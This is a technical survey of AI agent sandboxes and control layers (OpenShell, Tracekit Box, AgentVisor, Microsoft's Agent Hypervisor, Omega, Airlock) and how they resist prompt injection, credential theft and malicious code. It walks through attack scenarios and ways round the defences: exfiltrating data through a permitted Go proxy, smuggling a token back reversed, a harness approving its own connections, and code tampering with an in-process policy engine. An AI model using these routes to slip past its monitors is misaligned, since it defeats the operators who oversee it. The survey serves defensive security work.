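According to NVIDIA's documentation, file and process rules stay fixed for the life of a sandbox, but network rules can change while the agent runs, which is useful because nobody can list every host in advance. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* reports that an agent can ask the supervisor for more network access.

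Each such request is a chance for a manipulated agent to get around the policy. To guard against this, NVIDIA uses a *policy prover*, which applies formal logic to compare a proposed policy with limits the operator has set. It either proves that the policy stays within those limits or finds a specific action that would exceed them. If Ana's limit were "no writing to the main branch", the prover could reject a proposal that granted full access to the code host, and show her why. The prover can establish what a policy permits, but a permitted action may still do harm, so HotHardware overstates what it does by describing it as verifying the safety of the agent's actions.

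NVIDIA tested the approach on a protected GitHub repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that hostile agents tried to gain write access in ten 30-minute sessions and two lasting two hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal, which was malformed and included write permission. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only nine hours of testing by the vendor. Because the proposal was malformed, its rejection is also weak evidence of how OpenShell would treat a well-formed one.

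For its own servers, NVIDIA offers a second layer called Sentry, which is unrelated to gVisor's Sentry. It runs on a BlueField-4 card, a separate processor from the one that runs the agent, and sits between the agent and its model. Code that took over the host's software would therefore still be monitored from outside the host. NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, but HotHardware found few details about what the quarantine involves.

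### A virtual machine with no network card

Tracekit Box runs each job in its own Firecracker microVM with no network card. The guest can communicate only over Firecracker's direct channel to the host. A background program on the host, the daemon, uses that channel to start commands in the guest, accept its web requests and collect its changes to the project. Ghosh calls these exits "doors". Without a network card, the guest cannot make DNS queries, so the host looks up names for it.

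At each door, the daemon consults a *signer*, a separate program that applies a policy and signs a record of each decision. If the signer stops responding, Box refuses all further commands and connections.

Ana could start a job as follows. The options are Ghosh's, while the code host and the script are invented.

```
tkbox run --name fix --image python:3.12-slim --workspace . \
  --allow pypi --secret CODE=env:CODE_TOKEN@code.example
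tkbox exec fix -- ./install-and-test.sh
```

The first command copies her project into the microVM, without its `.git` folder or any files that usually hold credentials. It also allows connections to Python's package site and the code host.

When a program in the guest requests a permitted host, the daemon's proxy looks up the host's address once, checks it and queries the signer. It then connects to the address it checked, so an attacker cannot point the name at a different address between the check and the connection. The proxy blocks private addresses and the cloud metadata address even if Ana has put them on the list.

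A host that is not on the list needs approval from the signer and then from Ana, who has two minutes to answer. The proxy looks up the host's name only after she agrees, because the lookup itself could carry data to whoever runs the domain's name server.

### What a placeholder can do

The `--secret` option ties the token to exact host names and to one header, `Authorization` unless Ana chooses another. The real token stays on the host machine. Inside the microVM, the variable `CODE` contains a placeholder, `tkbox_CODE_` followed by 32 random-looking characters. What happens when the agent uses the placeholder depends on where the agent sends it.

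| Where the agent sends the placeholder | What happens |
|---|---|
| To the code host, in the `Authorization` header | The proxy inserts the real token and records its use |
| To the code host, anywhere else in the request | The proxy blocks the request and records the attempt |
| To another permitted host, unencrypted | The proxy blocks the request and records the attempt |
| To another permitted host, over HTTPS | The placeholder gets out, but it is worthless there |
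| To a host that is not on the list | Nothing leaves unless the signer and Ana both approve the connection |

The fourth row follows from which traffic the proxy decrypts. To insert the token, the proxy has to decrypt traffic to the code host, using a certificate authority created for this one microVM and valid only for the hosts tied to a secret. By default it leaves other HTTPS traffic encrypted and sees only the host, port and server name. With `inspect: all`, the proxy reads every permitted HTTPS connection and blocks the placeholder there too, but this setting breaks programs that accept only a particular certificate from a service.

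Box also guards against a service that sends the token back. The proxy overwrites the real token in the headers and body of replies from the code host, including copies in several common encodings such as hexadecimal and base64. The replacement has the same length, so the reply still matches the size the service declared. The proxy requests uncompressed replies and refuses partial ones, where it could miss a token. A service could presumably get the token past the filter by returning it in some other form, such as reversed.

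Box also searches outgoing requests for the token's real value and blocks any that contain it outside the proper header. Before the job starts, it won't copy a project file into the sandbox if the file contains the token.

Both NVIDIA and Abdollahi et al. describe OpenShell as keeping keys out of the sandbox, but Ghosh's comparison of agent sandboxes lists it among those that do not. Box's clearer advantages over OpenShell are its signed record and its handling of file changes.

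### A record that others can check

The owner of an ordinary log file can edit it. Box's signer gives each record a digital signature and links it to the one before, so a later change to any record breaks the chain. At the end of a job, Ana can export the records as one file, which anybody can check without access to her machine. The file shows which commands and connections the signer allowed or refused, and the names but not the values of the secrets the agent used.

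In Ghosh's published example, an operator manually tried each route out of the sandbox. The run produced 102 records, including decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections. The signer's default rules flagged all 39 connections for review, including routine package downloads, so the flags didn't help a reviewer tell which connections needed attention.

The record covers only what crosses the sandbox boundary. If Ana's harness stays on the host and starts each command separately, the record includes every command. If the whole agent runs inside the microVM, the record includes only the command that starts it, its connections and its file changes. Ghosh accepts this gap because hostile code could kill or deceive a monitor inside the guest.

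A signature also proves only that a record has not changed since it was signed. In the simplest setup, the signer runs under the same user account as the daemon, so any other process under that account could forge records. All of Ghosh's published records were produced this way. If the signer runs under its own account, only the administrator could still forge them. A witness on a second machine can detect whether the log is later rewritten.

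Firecracker also runs under the same account, and Box does not yet use the *jailer*, Firecracker's tool for confining its own process. Code that escaped the microVM by taking over Firecracker would still be restricted by a system-call filter, but it might be able to forge records and read the real keys.

### Tests and delays

Ghosh ran 13 automated checks on a rented machine, and Box passed them all. The times for some checks give a rough idea of its speed.

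| Check | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Run an ordinary command | Allowed | 0.06 s |
| Run a command that would kill the signer | Refused before it started | 0.01 s |
| Contact the cloud metadata address | Refused | 0.08 s |
| Send a secret in its proper header | The server received the real value | 0.10 s |
| Send the placeholder in another header | Blocked | 0.09 s |
| Install a Python package | Succeeded | 2.25 s |
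| Contact a host that is not on the list | Held until the program gave up | 5.39 s |

These times measure whole tests, not the added delay, and Ghosh published no performance benchmark. The 13 checks took about 23 seconds of the full 28.5-second run, leaving less than six seconds for downloading the image, booting and other set-up.

Checking outgoing traffic is probably too quick to matter for most agents. In tests of OpenClaw by Abdollahi and colleagues, a task took about a minute and a half and opened about 15 new HTTPS connections. Even if the checks added the full 0.1 seconds of Ghosh's secret test to each connection, the total delay would be about 1.5 seconds. Waiting for a person to approve a host takes much longer.

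NVIDIA claims OpenShell has "minimal overhead" on its own Vera processors, but Help Net Security's report gives no figure. Abdollahi and colleagues measured one part of the overhead on a small development board. Two processes in separate containers, arranged like OpenShell's broker and supervisor, exchanged data at speeds within 13% of two processes running side by side.

Ghosh also fuzzed the code that handles untrusted data, feeding it large amounts of malformed input, and found nine faults, which the project has fixed. The most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong site while the record named the right one. It is good that this fault was found before attackers discovered it, but it also shows how much the sandbox's security depends on a new and complicated proxy, the kind of component that failed at Anthropic. Nobody has yet tested Box by instructing a capable agent to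 escape from it.

### The stolen token, and the harmful change

In situation (a), hidden instructions in the issue tell Ana's agent to send the token to an unknown server. In Box, the agent finds only the placeholder, and its connection waits for Ana's approval. She doesn't give it, so the proxy refuses the connection after two minutes, and the signed record shows the attempt. If she approved the connection by mistake, the attacker would receive only the useless placeholder. OpenShell's supervisor would likewise refuse a connection to a host missing from the policy, and the agent would have only a fake token to send.

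Posting the token in a public comment on the code host fails in Box too, because the placeholder would be in the body of the request. But the agent could post Ana's private source code there, because that request would carry the placeholder in the correct header and the proxy would insert the real token and send it on. Box restricts which hosts an agent may contact, but it doesn't restrict what information the agent sends them. OpenShell can block such a comment if Ana permits only reading or writes a rule that distinguishes comments from proposals.

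Neither system can detect a bad bug fix. The hidden instructions might tell the agent to weaken a password check and submit the change as its proposal. The host, method and token would all be correct, so the request would pass. Only a code reviewer or a good test would catch the problem.

Box narrows this route for changes to Ana's own copy of the project. The changes leave the microVM as a patch, a list of edits, and the signer decides on each file before Box writes any. Files that can start programs automatically, such as build workflows and editor tasks, need Ana's explicit consent. The `.git` folder never enters the microVM and Box rejects patches that touch it, so a malicious package cannot plant a git hook there, although it could through the shared folder in Docker Sandboxes. But ordinary source files need no special consent, and any code in them runs with Ana's permissions once she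 tests the project on her laptop.

Ana could also leave the token out. The agent can work on the copied project, and she can then review the patch and open the proposal herself. This is less convenient for her, but it means the agent cannot act on the code host.

In situation (b), hostile code controls the whole sandbox but still cannot read the token. It can use the token through the proxy until the job ends, so the damage depends on what the token permits. Biometric Update notes that HashiCorp's Vault, which works with OpenShell, can issue short-lived credentials with restricted access. Neither OpenShell nor Box protects the real keys in situation (c), where the attacker controls the host.

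### Permitted services and the people who approve them

Some permitted services pass data on to other servers. Ghosh's example is the Go programming language's public package proxy, which fetches packages from whatever host is in the request. An agent with access to the proxy can use it to send project data to a server of its choice, even though Ana's list contains only the proxy. The only remedy is to remove the proxy from the list, but a Go project may need it.

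The attack on Claude Cowork would probably also work in Box if the agent ran inside the microVM and called its model from there. The model provider's address would have to be on the allowlist, and the attacker's key is neither the placeholder nor a value that Box checks for.

Somebody has to keep the rules current as projects change. Box supplies ready-made lists for common tasks, such as installing Python packages, and OpenShell's prover can catch a rule that grants too much. Ana still has to decide which limits the prover should check and which hosts to approve. An agent in Box can have up to 16 requests waiting for her at once, which encourages the inattention that Anthropic observed in its users. Box also accepts approvals from any process under her user account, so a harness that runs there and can execute commands could approve its own connections. Ghosh advises running the harness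 under a different account.

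## AgentVisor and Microsoft's Agent Hypervisor: checking tool calls in software

A harness usually gives the model a list of tools, such as one for reading email and one for making payments. The model names a tool and supplies its arguments, and the harness runs it. AgentVisor and Microsoft's Agent Hypervisor check the call before the tool runs, whereas OpenShell and Tracekit Box mostly check the resulting network traffic.

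AgentVisor and Microsoft's Agent Hypervisor take their names from hypervisors because control passes in a similar way, but neither creates a virtual machine. A real hypervisor lets a guest kernel run freely until it attempts something privileged, and then the processor hands control to the hypervisor. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang et al., 2026) treats the agent as an untrusted "Guest" that can read and plan as it likes but must send every tool call to a trusted "Visor" first. Microsoft (2026) explains its toolkit similarly, comparing agents to untrusted programs that share resources with little supervision, a problem that operating systems solved decades ago with kernels, privilege rings and process isolation. An important difference is that a tool-call checker controls only what the agent does through its tools, whereas a processor confines everything a guest kernel does.

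### A payment as a connection and as a tool call

Suppose Ana has a second agent, which pays invoices through a tool connected to her bank. When it pays a supplier, the kernel receives a request to connect to the bank's address and then some encrypted data to send. A rule at that level can allow the bank or block it. A tool-call checker receives something like this, with an invented supplier:

```
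make_payment(recipient="Northway Paper", amount=240, currency="GBP")
```

Ana can now allow payments only to her usual suppliers and up to £500. If a planted instruction replaces the supplier with a stranger, the kernel still receives a request to connect to the bank, but the checker receives the stranger's details as the recipient and can block the payment. A proxy that decrypts traffic could find the same details, but Ana would need to write its rules for her bank's format.

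Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes checking a tool call as deciding whether this agent may use this tool, with these arguments, at this time. Microsoft's toolkit decides by applying rules written in advance. AgentVisor uses a second language model to judge the call against the user's request, which avoids the need to write a rule for every tool but makes the decision less predictable.

### One tool call through AgentVisor

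Suppose Ana asks the agent to summarise her morning's email, and one message contains hidden instructions to pay £900 to a stranger.

1. The agent reads the messages and proposes the payment. AgentVisor intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. The visor receives the operator's standing instructions, Ana's request, the proposed call and a trimmed history of earlier calls. The history gives each tool's name and arguments, with a short summary or status for the result. It leaves out the emails themselves, so the hidden instructions cannot address the visor directly.
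3. The *suitability* check asks whether the operator's instructions allow this assistant to use this tool. An assistant meant only for reading email would fail here. Ana's agent is allowed to make payments, so it passes.
4. The *taint* check asks whether the call serves the user's request or a reasonable step towards it. Ana asked for a summary, so the payment fails.
5. The *integrity* check, which this call never reaches, compares the arguments with what the user asked for and what earlier steps established. It is meant for cases where Ana did request a payment and an email changed the recipient.
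6. The visor sends the agent a "semantic exception". This says which check failed and why, what the agent must avoid, and which goal it may still pursue. The agent proposes a new call, and the harness runs it.

In AgentVisor's taint check, the visor assesses whether the tool call fits the task. AgentVisor does not attach taint labels, which in security research usually follow untrusted data through a program.

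The last step has a gap, because nothing checks the agent's second proposal. In Ying and colleagues' formal description, however, the agent doesn't receive the raw emails for that attempt, which should remove most planted instructions. They also tried up to three rounds of correction, and the share of successful attacks on a benchmark of planted instructions stayed at 1.73%, so the attacks that succeeded had probably passed the visor's first check. Still, if the agent is untrusted, the visor should check its second proposal as well as its first.

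### Attack success and lost work

Ying and colleagues tested agents based on GPT-4o and GLM-4.7, with the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as the visor. They used seven handwritten styles of attack.

In the first set of tests, the attacker was the user, who added a forbidden task to an ordinary one. The 4,900 cases came from OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark that combines seven language tasks. The attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 83% to 97% of cases without a defence, depending on the attack style, and in none with AgentVisor. When nobody attacked it, the agent completed slightly fewer tasks with AgentVisor (91.4%) than without it (94.3%).

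The second set used 629 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos. In these cases, the attack is planted in material that the agent reads. Six of the seven attack styles succeeded less than 4% of the time even with no defence, so they are a weak test of AgentVisor. Only the "Important" style, which presents the planted text as an important message, succeeded more often. The table gives the results for that style with GPT-4o.

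| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 57.7% | 45.1% |
| Sandwich: repeat the user's task after the untrusted text | 90.0% | 58.2% | 17.6% |
| Spotlighting: mark the untrusted text | 62.5% | 61.0% | 0.3% |
| DeBERTa: a trained detector that ends the task | 40.0% | 19.8% | 3.6% |
| AgentVisor | 85.0% | 63.8% | 0.7% |

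Spotlighting stopped slightly more attacks than AgentVisor, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks with it. AgentVisor caused no such loss on this benchmark, although it interfered with some tasks under attack. Under the simplest style of attack, the agent completed 65.2% of its tasks with AgentVisor and 76.2% without it. With GLM-4.7 as the agent, AgentVisor reduced the success rate of the "Important" attack from 15.2% to 0.9%.

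Removing parts of the design showed what each contributed. Without the suitability check, 39% of attacks by users succeeded. Attacks in retrieved material succeeded 13.3% of the time without the taint check and 8.9% without the integrity check. The second attempt had the largest effect on task completion. When tasks were attacked through retrieved material, the agent completed 66.7% of them if it could try again after a blocked call, and 13.3% if the visor only blocked the call.

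The extra model calls increased the time for an ordinary task with several steps from 6.45 to 9.10 seconds, and for one under attack from 6.58 to 11.25 seconds. They also use more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, but Ying and colleagues give no figure for the cost.

### How a language model can misjudge a call

These results are only weak evidence of how well the defence would withstand an attacker who keeps trying. Ying and colleagues left out attacks in which a program searches for wording that defeats a particular model, because they considered such attacks expensive and often ineffective in new settings. They did test instructions that told the defence to skip its check, and none succeeded. But they did not let an attacker rewrite each injection over several rounds, as Hempel and colleagues did with Kairos.

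An attacker's text can still reach the visor even though the emails are hidden from it. The agent reads the emails before writing the arguments of its calls, so it may copy planted text into those arguments. The history's summaries of untrusted results could also contain some of that text. AgentVisor marks the history as data, not instructions, but the visor is a language model and may sometimes follow instructions in the history anyway.

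Checking a payment is harder when Ana lets untrusted material determine what the agent should do. If she asks the agent to pay the bills that arrived today, the right recipients and amounts are in emails that the visor cannot read. A forged invoice fits her request as well as a genuine one. Even if the summary includes the invoice's details, the visor can confirm only that the payment matches the invoice. Ana's fixed list of suppliers would stop the payment for a forged invoice, because the list does not depend on the email.

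### Rings and trust scores

Microsoft's Agent Hypervisor is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source collection that Microsoft released in April 2026 and still labels a preview. The hypervisor sorts agents into four "execution rings", named after a processor's privilege levels, and sets limits for each ring. Another part of the toolkit, Agent OS, compares each tool call with the operator's written rules.

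| Ring | What the agent may do | Condition | Actions per second (short burst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, root | Change the hypervisor's settings and penalties | Approval by a designated witness | 100 (200) |
| 1, privileged | Take irreversible actions | Trust score above 0.95, plus a consensus | 50 (100) |
| 2, standard | Take reversible actions | Trust score above 0.60 | 20 (40) |
| 3, sandbox | Read only | None; unknown agents start here | 5 (10) |

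An agent in ring 3 can take ten actions at once and then five per second. Such limits stop an agent stuck in a loop, but they may not prevent theft, which can take only one payment. Another component compares the agent's behaviour with expected behaviour and can move the agent to a lower ring or shut it down. An agent with a low score can also move up if a trusted agent vouches for it, but both lose standing if the low-scoring agent misbehaves. Microsoft has designed a way to move an agent to a higher ring for a few minutes, but the preview version rejects every such request.

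How well the rings work depends on the trust scores. In Microsoft's introductory example, the program that adds an agent supplies a score of 0.85, which puts the agent in ring 2. Operators can instead connect an outside service to calculate scores, but a score based on past behaviour changes too late to stop prompt injection. Ana's agent could have a perfect record, read a poisoned email and make a bad payment a second later, before its score changed.

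Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose a few named states, such as normal, restricted and quarantined, instead of opaque scores. Fixed triggers, such as repeated refusals, would determine an agent's state, so an operator could tell exactly why it lost access. This approach too would miss an agent whose first bad action is one the rules allow.

### Undoing steps and stopping agents

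The Agent Hypervisor can group actions into a *saga*, a term from databases for a series of steps, each with its own undo operation. In Microsoft's example, one agent sets up a virtual machine and another installs an application on it. If the installation fails, the hypervisor undoes the completed steps in reverse order, in this case by removing the virtual machine. If an undo operation also fails, the hypervisor escalates the problem and penalises the agent.

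This is useful for cleaning up half-finished work if the developer has written the undo operations. It gives much less protection against an attack. A fraudulent payment that goes through counts as a successful step, so it does not trigger compensation, and a refund would need the thief's cooperation.

The *kill switch* ends an agent's session and hands its unfinished steps to a substitute. An operator can trigger it, as can unusual behaviour, too many actions, an attempt to use a higher ring, or a session that runs too long. The handover avoids leaving a job half done, but a planted instruction may have produced the remaining steps, so somebody should review them before the substitute takes over.

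### What the 268 microseconds cover

Microsoft reports that its "full governance pipeline" takes 268 microseconds on average. The measurement covers creating a session, adding an agent, writing three log entries, running one saga step and closing the session. The listed steps include no call to a language model or to a real bank or email service. The figure is believable for bookkeeping inside one program, and is much too small to notice next to the time a model takes to reply.

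AgentVisor added 0.83 seconds to a short task, roughly 3,000 times Microsoft's figure. The figures measure different work, since Microsoft's pipeline follows fixed rules and AgentVisor waits for a model to judge whether a call makes sense. Microsoft's figure also leaves out communication between agents on different machines. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* puts the overhead of that communication at 5 to 50 milliseconds per exchange, mostly for checking signatures and crossing the network.

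The Agent Hypervisor's documentation reports 644 passing software tests but does not measure how many attacks the hypervisor stops. Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 of them hostile, against a model protected only by written safety instructions, and reported violations in 26.67% of cases. This result is a good argument for checks outside the model, but the test did not include the hypervisor. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports that independent testers found 15 ways around the toolkit's checks, and it cites no production deployments.

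Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit does not detect planted instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning. The toolkit also checks each call separately, so it misses harmful combinations of permitted actions, such as reading the customer database and then posting the list on Slack. ClawLess's history-based rules address this problem, and Microsoft says it is working on policies that cover several steps. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, it allows every action, so operators need to turn on the strict mode, which denies actions by default.

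### What isolation leaves out

Sharma and Shah argue that tool calls need their own layer of control because hypervisors "address isolation, not governance". A virtual machine does not establish which agent is acting, who authorized it or when that authority ends, and it keeps no record of why an action took place. They want a log that connects the agent's observations, its proposed action, the policy decision, the tool that ran and the result.

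For Ana's bad payment, the host of a virtual machine could report that the guest sent a few kilobytes to the bank. The fuller log would show that the agent had just read a particular email and then proposed paying a stranger £900, and which rule allowed the payment. This would not prove that the email caused the payment. Sharma and Shah accept that nobody can reliably replay a model's reasoning, and ask only for enough detail to reconstruct the agent's input and repeat the policy decision.

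Sharma and Shah's claim is correct for isolation on its own, but operators can add the missing parts without a new operating system. Agyn gives each running agent a certificate, and Tracekit Box signs a record of the commands and connections that cross its boundary, though the record doesn't include what the agent had read. Sharma and Shah's paper is a proposal with no experiments, so it doesn't show how much the fuller log would help in practice or what resources keeping it would take.

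### Code that makes no tool call

A tool-call checker has the opposite weakness. When Ana's bug-fixing agent asks to run `./install-and-test.sh`, the checker receives the name of an ordinary script. If the script installs a malicious package, the package can open the token file and connect to the attacker through system calls. These are not tool calls, so the checker does not examine them. AgentVisor's threat model excludes this case by assuming that the attacker cannot alter the tools or the environment where they run. AgentVisor therefore helps in situation (a), where a planted instruction misleads the agent, but does not contain the hostile code of situation (b).

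*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) raises a further objection to Microsoft's toolkit. The toolkit's policy engine normally runs in the same process as the agent, so hostile code in that process can change the rules or skip the check. A malicious library loaded by the agent's program could do this, but a model that only writes text could not. The paper promotes a rival design and bases its assessment on public documentation from May 2026. Microsoft nevertheless agrees on the main point. It describes the toolkit as "application-layer middleware", not isolation by the operating system or hardware, and recommends adding containers and network rules. Operators can also run the Agent Hypervisor as a separate service, which protects the hypervisor's memory but does not stop the agent from reaching a tool by another route.

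Sharma and Shah answer that operating-system and network controls must force every tool call through the checker. Ana could run her invoice agent in a virtual machine with no network route to the bank, and keep the bank's key with the payment tool, outside the virtual machine and behind the checker. To make a payment, a malicious package in the virtual machine would then have to submit a request to the checker, which could refuse it under Ana's rules based on the recipient or amount.

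## Omega and Airlock: designs that do not trust the host

A supervisor that keeps Ana's token away from her agent still has to hold the token in its own memory. In situation (c), an attacker who controls the host can usually copy it from there. Confidential virtual machines prevent the host from reading their memory, and Omega and Airlock both use them to build agent sandboxes. The designs differ mainly in where they put the supervisor.

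### What the host can no longer read

The hypervisor of an ordinary virtual machine controls the tables that map the guest's memory, so it can access any of that memory. Arm defines confidential computing as protecting data in use inside a hardware-backed environment that even privileged software cannot observe or modify.

Abdollahi and colleagues explain that Arm's version, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), moves control of the memory tables from the hypervisor to a small piece of trusted firmware, the Realm Management Monitor (RMM). The host still supplies memory and decides when the virtual machine runs, but it cannot read the machine's private memory or processor registers. Intel's equivalent is TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts each guest's memory and records who owns each page in a hardware table. It is already in commercial use, and Microsoft extended it to US government customers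 in March (*Announcing general availability of Azure Confidential Computing (ACC) virtual machines*, 2026).

The trusted computing base for Ana's token therefore no longer includes the host kernel or the hypervisor. It still includes the processor, its firmware and the software inside the virtual machine that handles the token.

The host can still prevent the virtual machine from running and detect when it is busy. It also usually carries the machine's disk and network traffic, which the guest has to encrypt. An ordinary graphics processor is outside the protection too, so the host can read a model's weights and prompts there.

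A confidential virtual machine protects its contents from the host, but it does little to protect the programs inside it from each other. If Ana puts her agent and its supervisor in the same confidential virtual machine, the host can't read the token, but hostile code that takes over the guest kernel can. This setup would protect her in situation (c) but wouldn't help in situation (b), where hostile code controls everything around the agent.

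### What a measurement proves

Protected memory is of little use if a dishonest host can start a doctored supervisor that sends the token to an attacker. Ana needs to know what is running before she hands over the token, and attestation tells her. On CCA, it works roughly like this:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the RMM computes a hash of its initial state, including the kernel and its start-up options. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. This hash is the *measurement*.
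2. Ana's computer sends the virtual machine a random number, called a challenge.
3. The virtual machine passes the challenge to the RMM, which returns a signed token containing the challenge and the measurement.
4. Ana's computer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. It also checks the challenge, because otherwise the host could send an old token from a time when the right software was running.

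Ana's computer sends the real credentials only after that. The RMM also keeps measurements that it can extend while the machine runs, so that they cover settings that arrive later.

The measurement identifies the software that started, but it does not show that the software is free of flaws or that nobody has taken it over since. Abdollahi and colleagues state that attestation does not prove that an agent is honest. This limitation matters especially with a language model, because so much of the agent's behaviour depends on text it reads after it starts. If Ana's agent reads a poisoned issue and obeys it, its measurement stays the same. Ana also needs a trustworthy source for the expected measurement, since a match with the wrong reference is useless.

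Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, try to close this gap for shared research clusters by attesting to agents' behaviour. Their system, AEGIS, gives each agent a list of permitted folders, destinations, tools and data volumes. A probe in each machine's kernel records the files an agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts. Every second, the machine sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which can have the cluster's scheduler slow, suspend or end the agent's job. The verifier also compares agents, and raises an alert if one writes a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, although neither action would look suspicious alone.

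AEGIS detects violations only after they happen. In tests on one machine, it caught all four types of attack after about half a second, by which time the agents had typically sent 50 to 519 bytes, enough for many access tokens. Li and colleagues also assume that each machine's kernel is trustworthy, so AEGIS doesn't help in situation (c).

### Omega: several agents in one confidential virtual machine

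*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) found that giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine is impractical for large numbers of agents, because each machine took about 18 seconds to start and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 of them per server. The paper's system, Omega, instead runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and separates the parts of that machine with AMD's *virtual machine privilege levels* (VMPLs). These are hardware levels inside a guest, and level 0 is the most powerful.

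| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted monitor | Measures the software at start-up and sets the memory permissions of the lower levels |
| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Start the agents, check their calls, keep the log, and manage storage and the graphics processor |
| 2 | Agents and the language model service | Do the work |

The processor checks each level's permissions for every page of memory, so an agent at level 2 cannot read the orchestrator's memory at level 1. There are too few levels to give each agent its own, so the platform separates the agents from each other with ordinary page tables, as a kernel separates programs.

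Omega's agents can reach the network and disk only through the platform. A malicious package therefore cannot avoid Omega's checks by opening its own connection, as it could with AgentVisor or Microsoft's toolkit. However, the checks suit Ana's invoice agent better than her bug-fixing agent, because they apply to calls to outside tools, and an outside tool that ran her project's tests would need its own sandbox.

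The language model runs on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. The platform checks the GPU's own attestation, then encrypts all data the two exchange. The cloud provider therefore cannot read the prompts, and no outside model company receives them.

Omega takes 8.3 seconds to measure the platform, 15.6 to measure the model and 1.6 to measure the agent, but it does this once and reuses the results. For each request, it also measures the input, the user's policy and the answer, which takes about 0.2 seconds. The user receives a report that links the answer to the model, agent and policy that produced it. Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works, and it covers the protocol but not the code.

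### Omega's rules, logs and missing layer

Omega's policies name the tools an agent may call and can limit the arguments and the number of calls. A rule for Ana's invoice agent might look like this, with invented names:

```
pay :- endpointIs("bank") ∧ functionIs("transfer")
       ∧ le(numCalls("transfer"), 1) ∧ userAllows("transfer")
```

The rule permits one transfer through the bank's tool, and only after Ana confirms it. The orchestrator evaluates the rule outside the agent, so the agent cannot skip or change it.

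Bodea and colleagues tried five types of attack with simulated tools. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases without policies and in none with them, although the defence against altered payments depended on the user refusing them. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the matching policies, so the result shows that the language can express the right rules, but not that an operator would think of them in advance. The policies also helped the agent recover, because it could react to a refusal. Under attack, an agent using GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call 71% of the time without a policy and 81% with one, compared with 99% without an attack. Each check took about 40 milliseconds.

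The orchestrator logs when agents start and stop, what they call and what the policy engine decides. The log is tamper-evident, and the user receives the relevant part with each answer. Omega encrypts the agents' long-term memory before storing it and numbers each entry with a trusted counter. Without the counter, a dishonest host could restore an old copy of the memory, such as one from before Ana removed a supplier, and the agent would accept it as current.

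Starting an agent in Omega took 3.3 times as long as starting a container but was 181 times as fast as starting a confidential virtual machine. The agents used about a tenth of the memory that separate confidential machines needed. In web tasks, each turn took 36% longer on average than with containers and 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines. Turns were 5% to 20% faster than with one confidential machine per agent.

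These figures come from a prototype without the privilege levels. Bodea and colleagues separately measured a round-trip switch between levels at about a hundredth of a millisecond, and estimated that the switches would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time. The estimate is plausible because an agent makes only a few calls per turn, but it covers only speed. The separation meant to protect the orchestrator from the agents remains untested.

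### Airlock: a second virtual machine for the supervisor

Airlock runs the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft published the design in November 2026. They assume that the agent has already taken over the kernel of its own virtual machine and that the host may be helping it.

```
agent's VM || supervisor's VM -> network and disk
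(agent,       (policy, credentials,
 broker)       file server, ledger)

host: supplies memory and processor time to both VMs, but cannot read either
```

Most of the software comes from OpenShell. The agent's machine contains the agent, its tools and OpenShell's broker, while the supervisor's machine contains the gateway, the supervisor and the compute driver. Existing agents still run unmodified.

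The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. It has two virtual devices, one for connections and one for files, and the supervisor's machine serves both.

In an ordinary virtual machine, the host has access to the memory through which a virtual device exchanges data, and it handles the signals that announce new work. It could therefore read the data or pass messages for a dishonest agent. Airlock changes the RMM to remove the host from these exchanges:

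- The RMM gives the two virtual machines a region of shared memory that nothing else can access. It also removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host and refuses to add more.
- The RMM delivers the signals itself and hides them from the state that it returns to the host. It rejects any signal on these channels that the host tries to forge.

Each virtual machine supplies a policy that identifies the other by its measurement. The RMM sets up the shared memory only if the two policies agree and the measurements match. Nobody can change the policies after that, and the supervisor machine's attestation token covers them. Ana can therefore use this one token to check that the right supervisor is running, that it is connected to the right agent machine, and that the agent's machine shares memory with nothing else.

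### One request and one file

Suppose Ana's agent wants to open its draft proposal on the code host. The broker catches the request and the supervisor checks it against her policy, as in OpenShell, but the request now travels between them through the connection device. If the policy allows the connection, Airlock also has the ledger program in the supervisor's machine write a record of it and send the record to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service outside the machine. The supervisor's machine waits for the service to return a signed receipt before it opens the connection through its own network card and sends the request, with the real token in place of the placeholder.

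Files follow a different path. Suppose a test program opens `/workspace/settings.py`.

1. The kernel in the agent's machine turns the system call into a request and sends it through the file device.
2. The file server in the supervisor's machine looks for the path inside the folder that it shares with the agent's machine. It does not follow links that lead out of that folder.
3. A policy engine decides whether this user account may open the file. The decision stays in force for as long as the file is open.
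4. The file server returns the data and queues a record for the ledger, without waiting for a receipt.

To save time, the agent's kernel batches small changes before sending them and caches files it has read, so some reads never reach the supervisor's machine. The ledger records every file the agent creates, renames or deletes, but keeps only one summary of reads and writes for each time a file is open.

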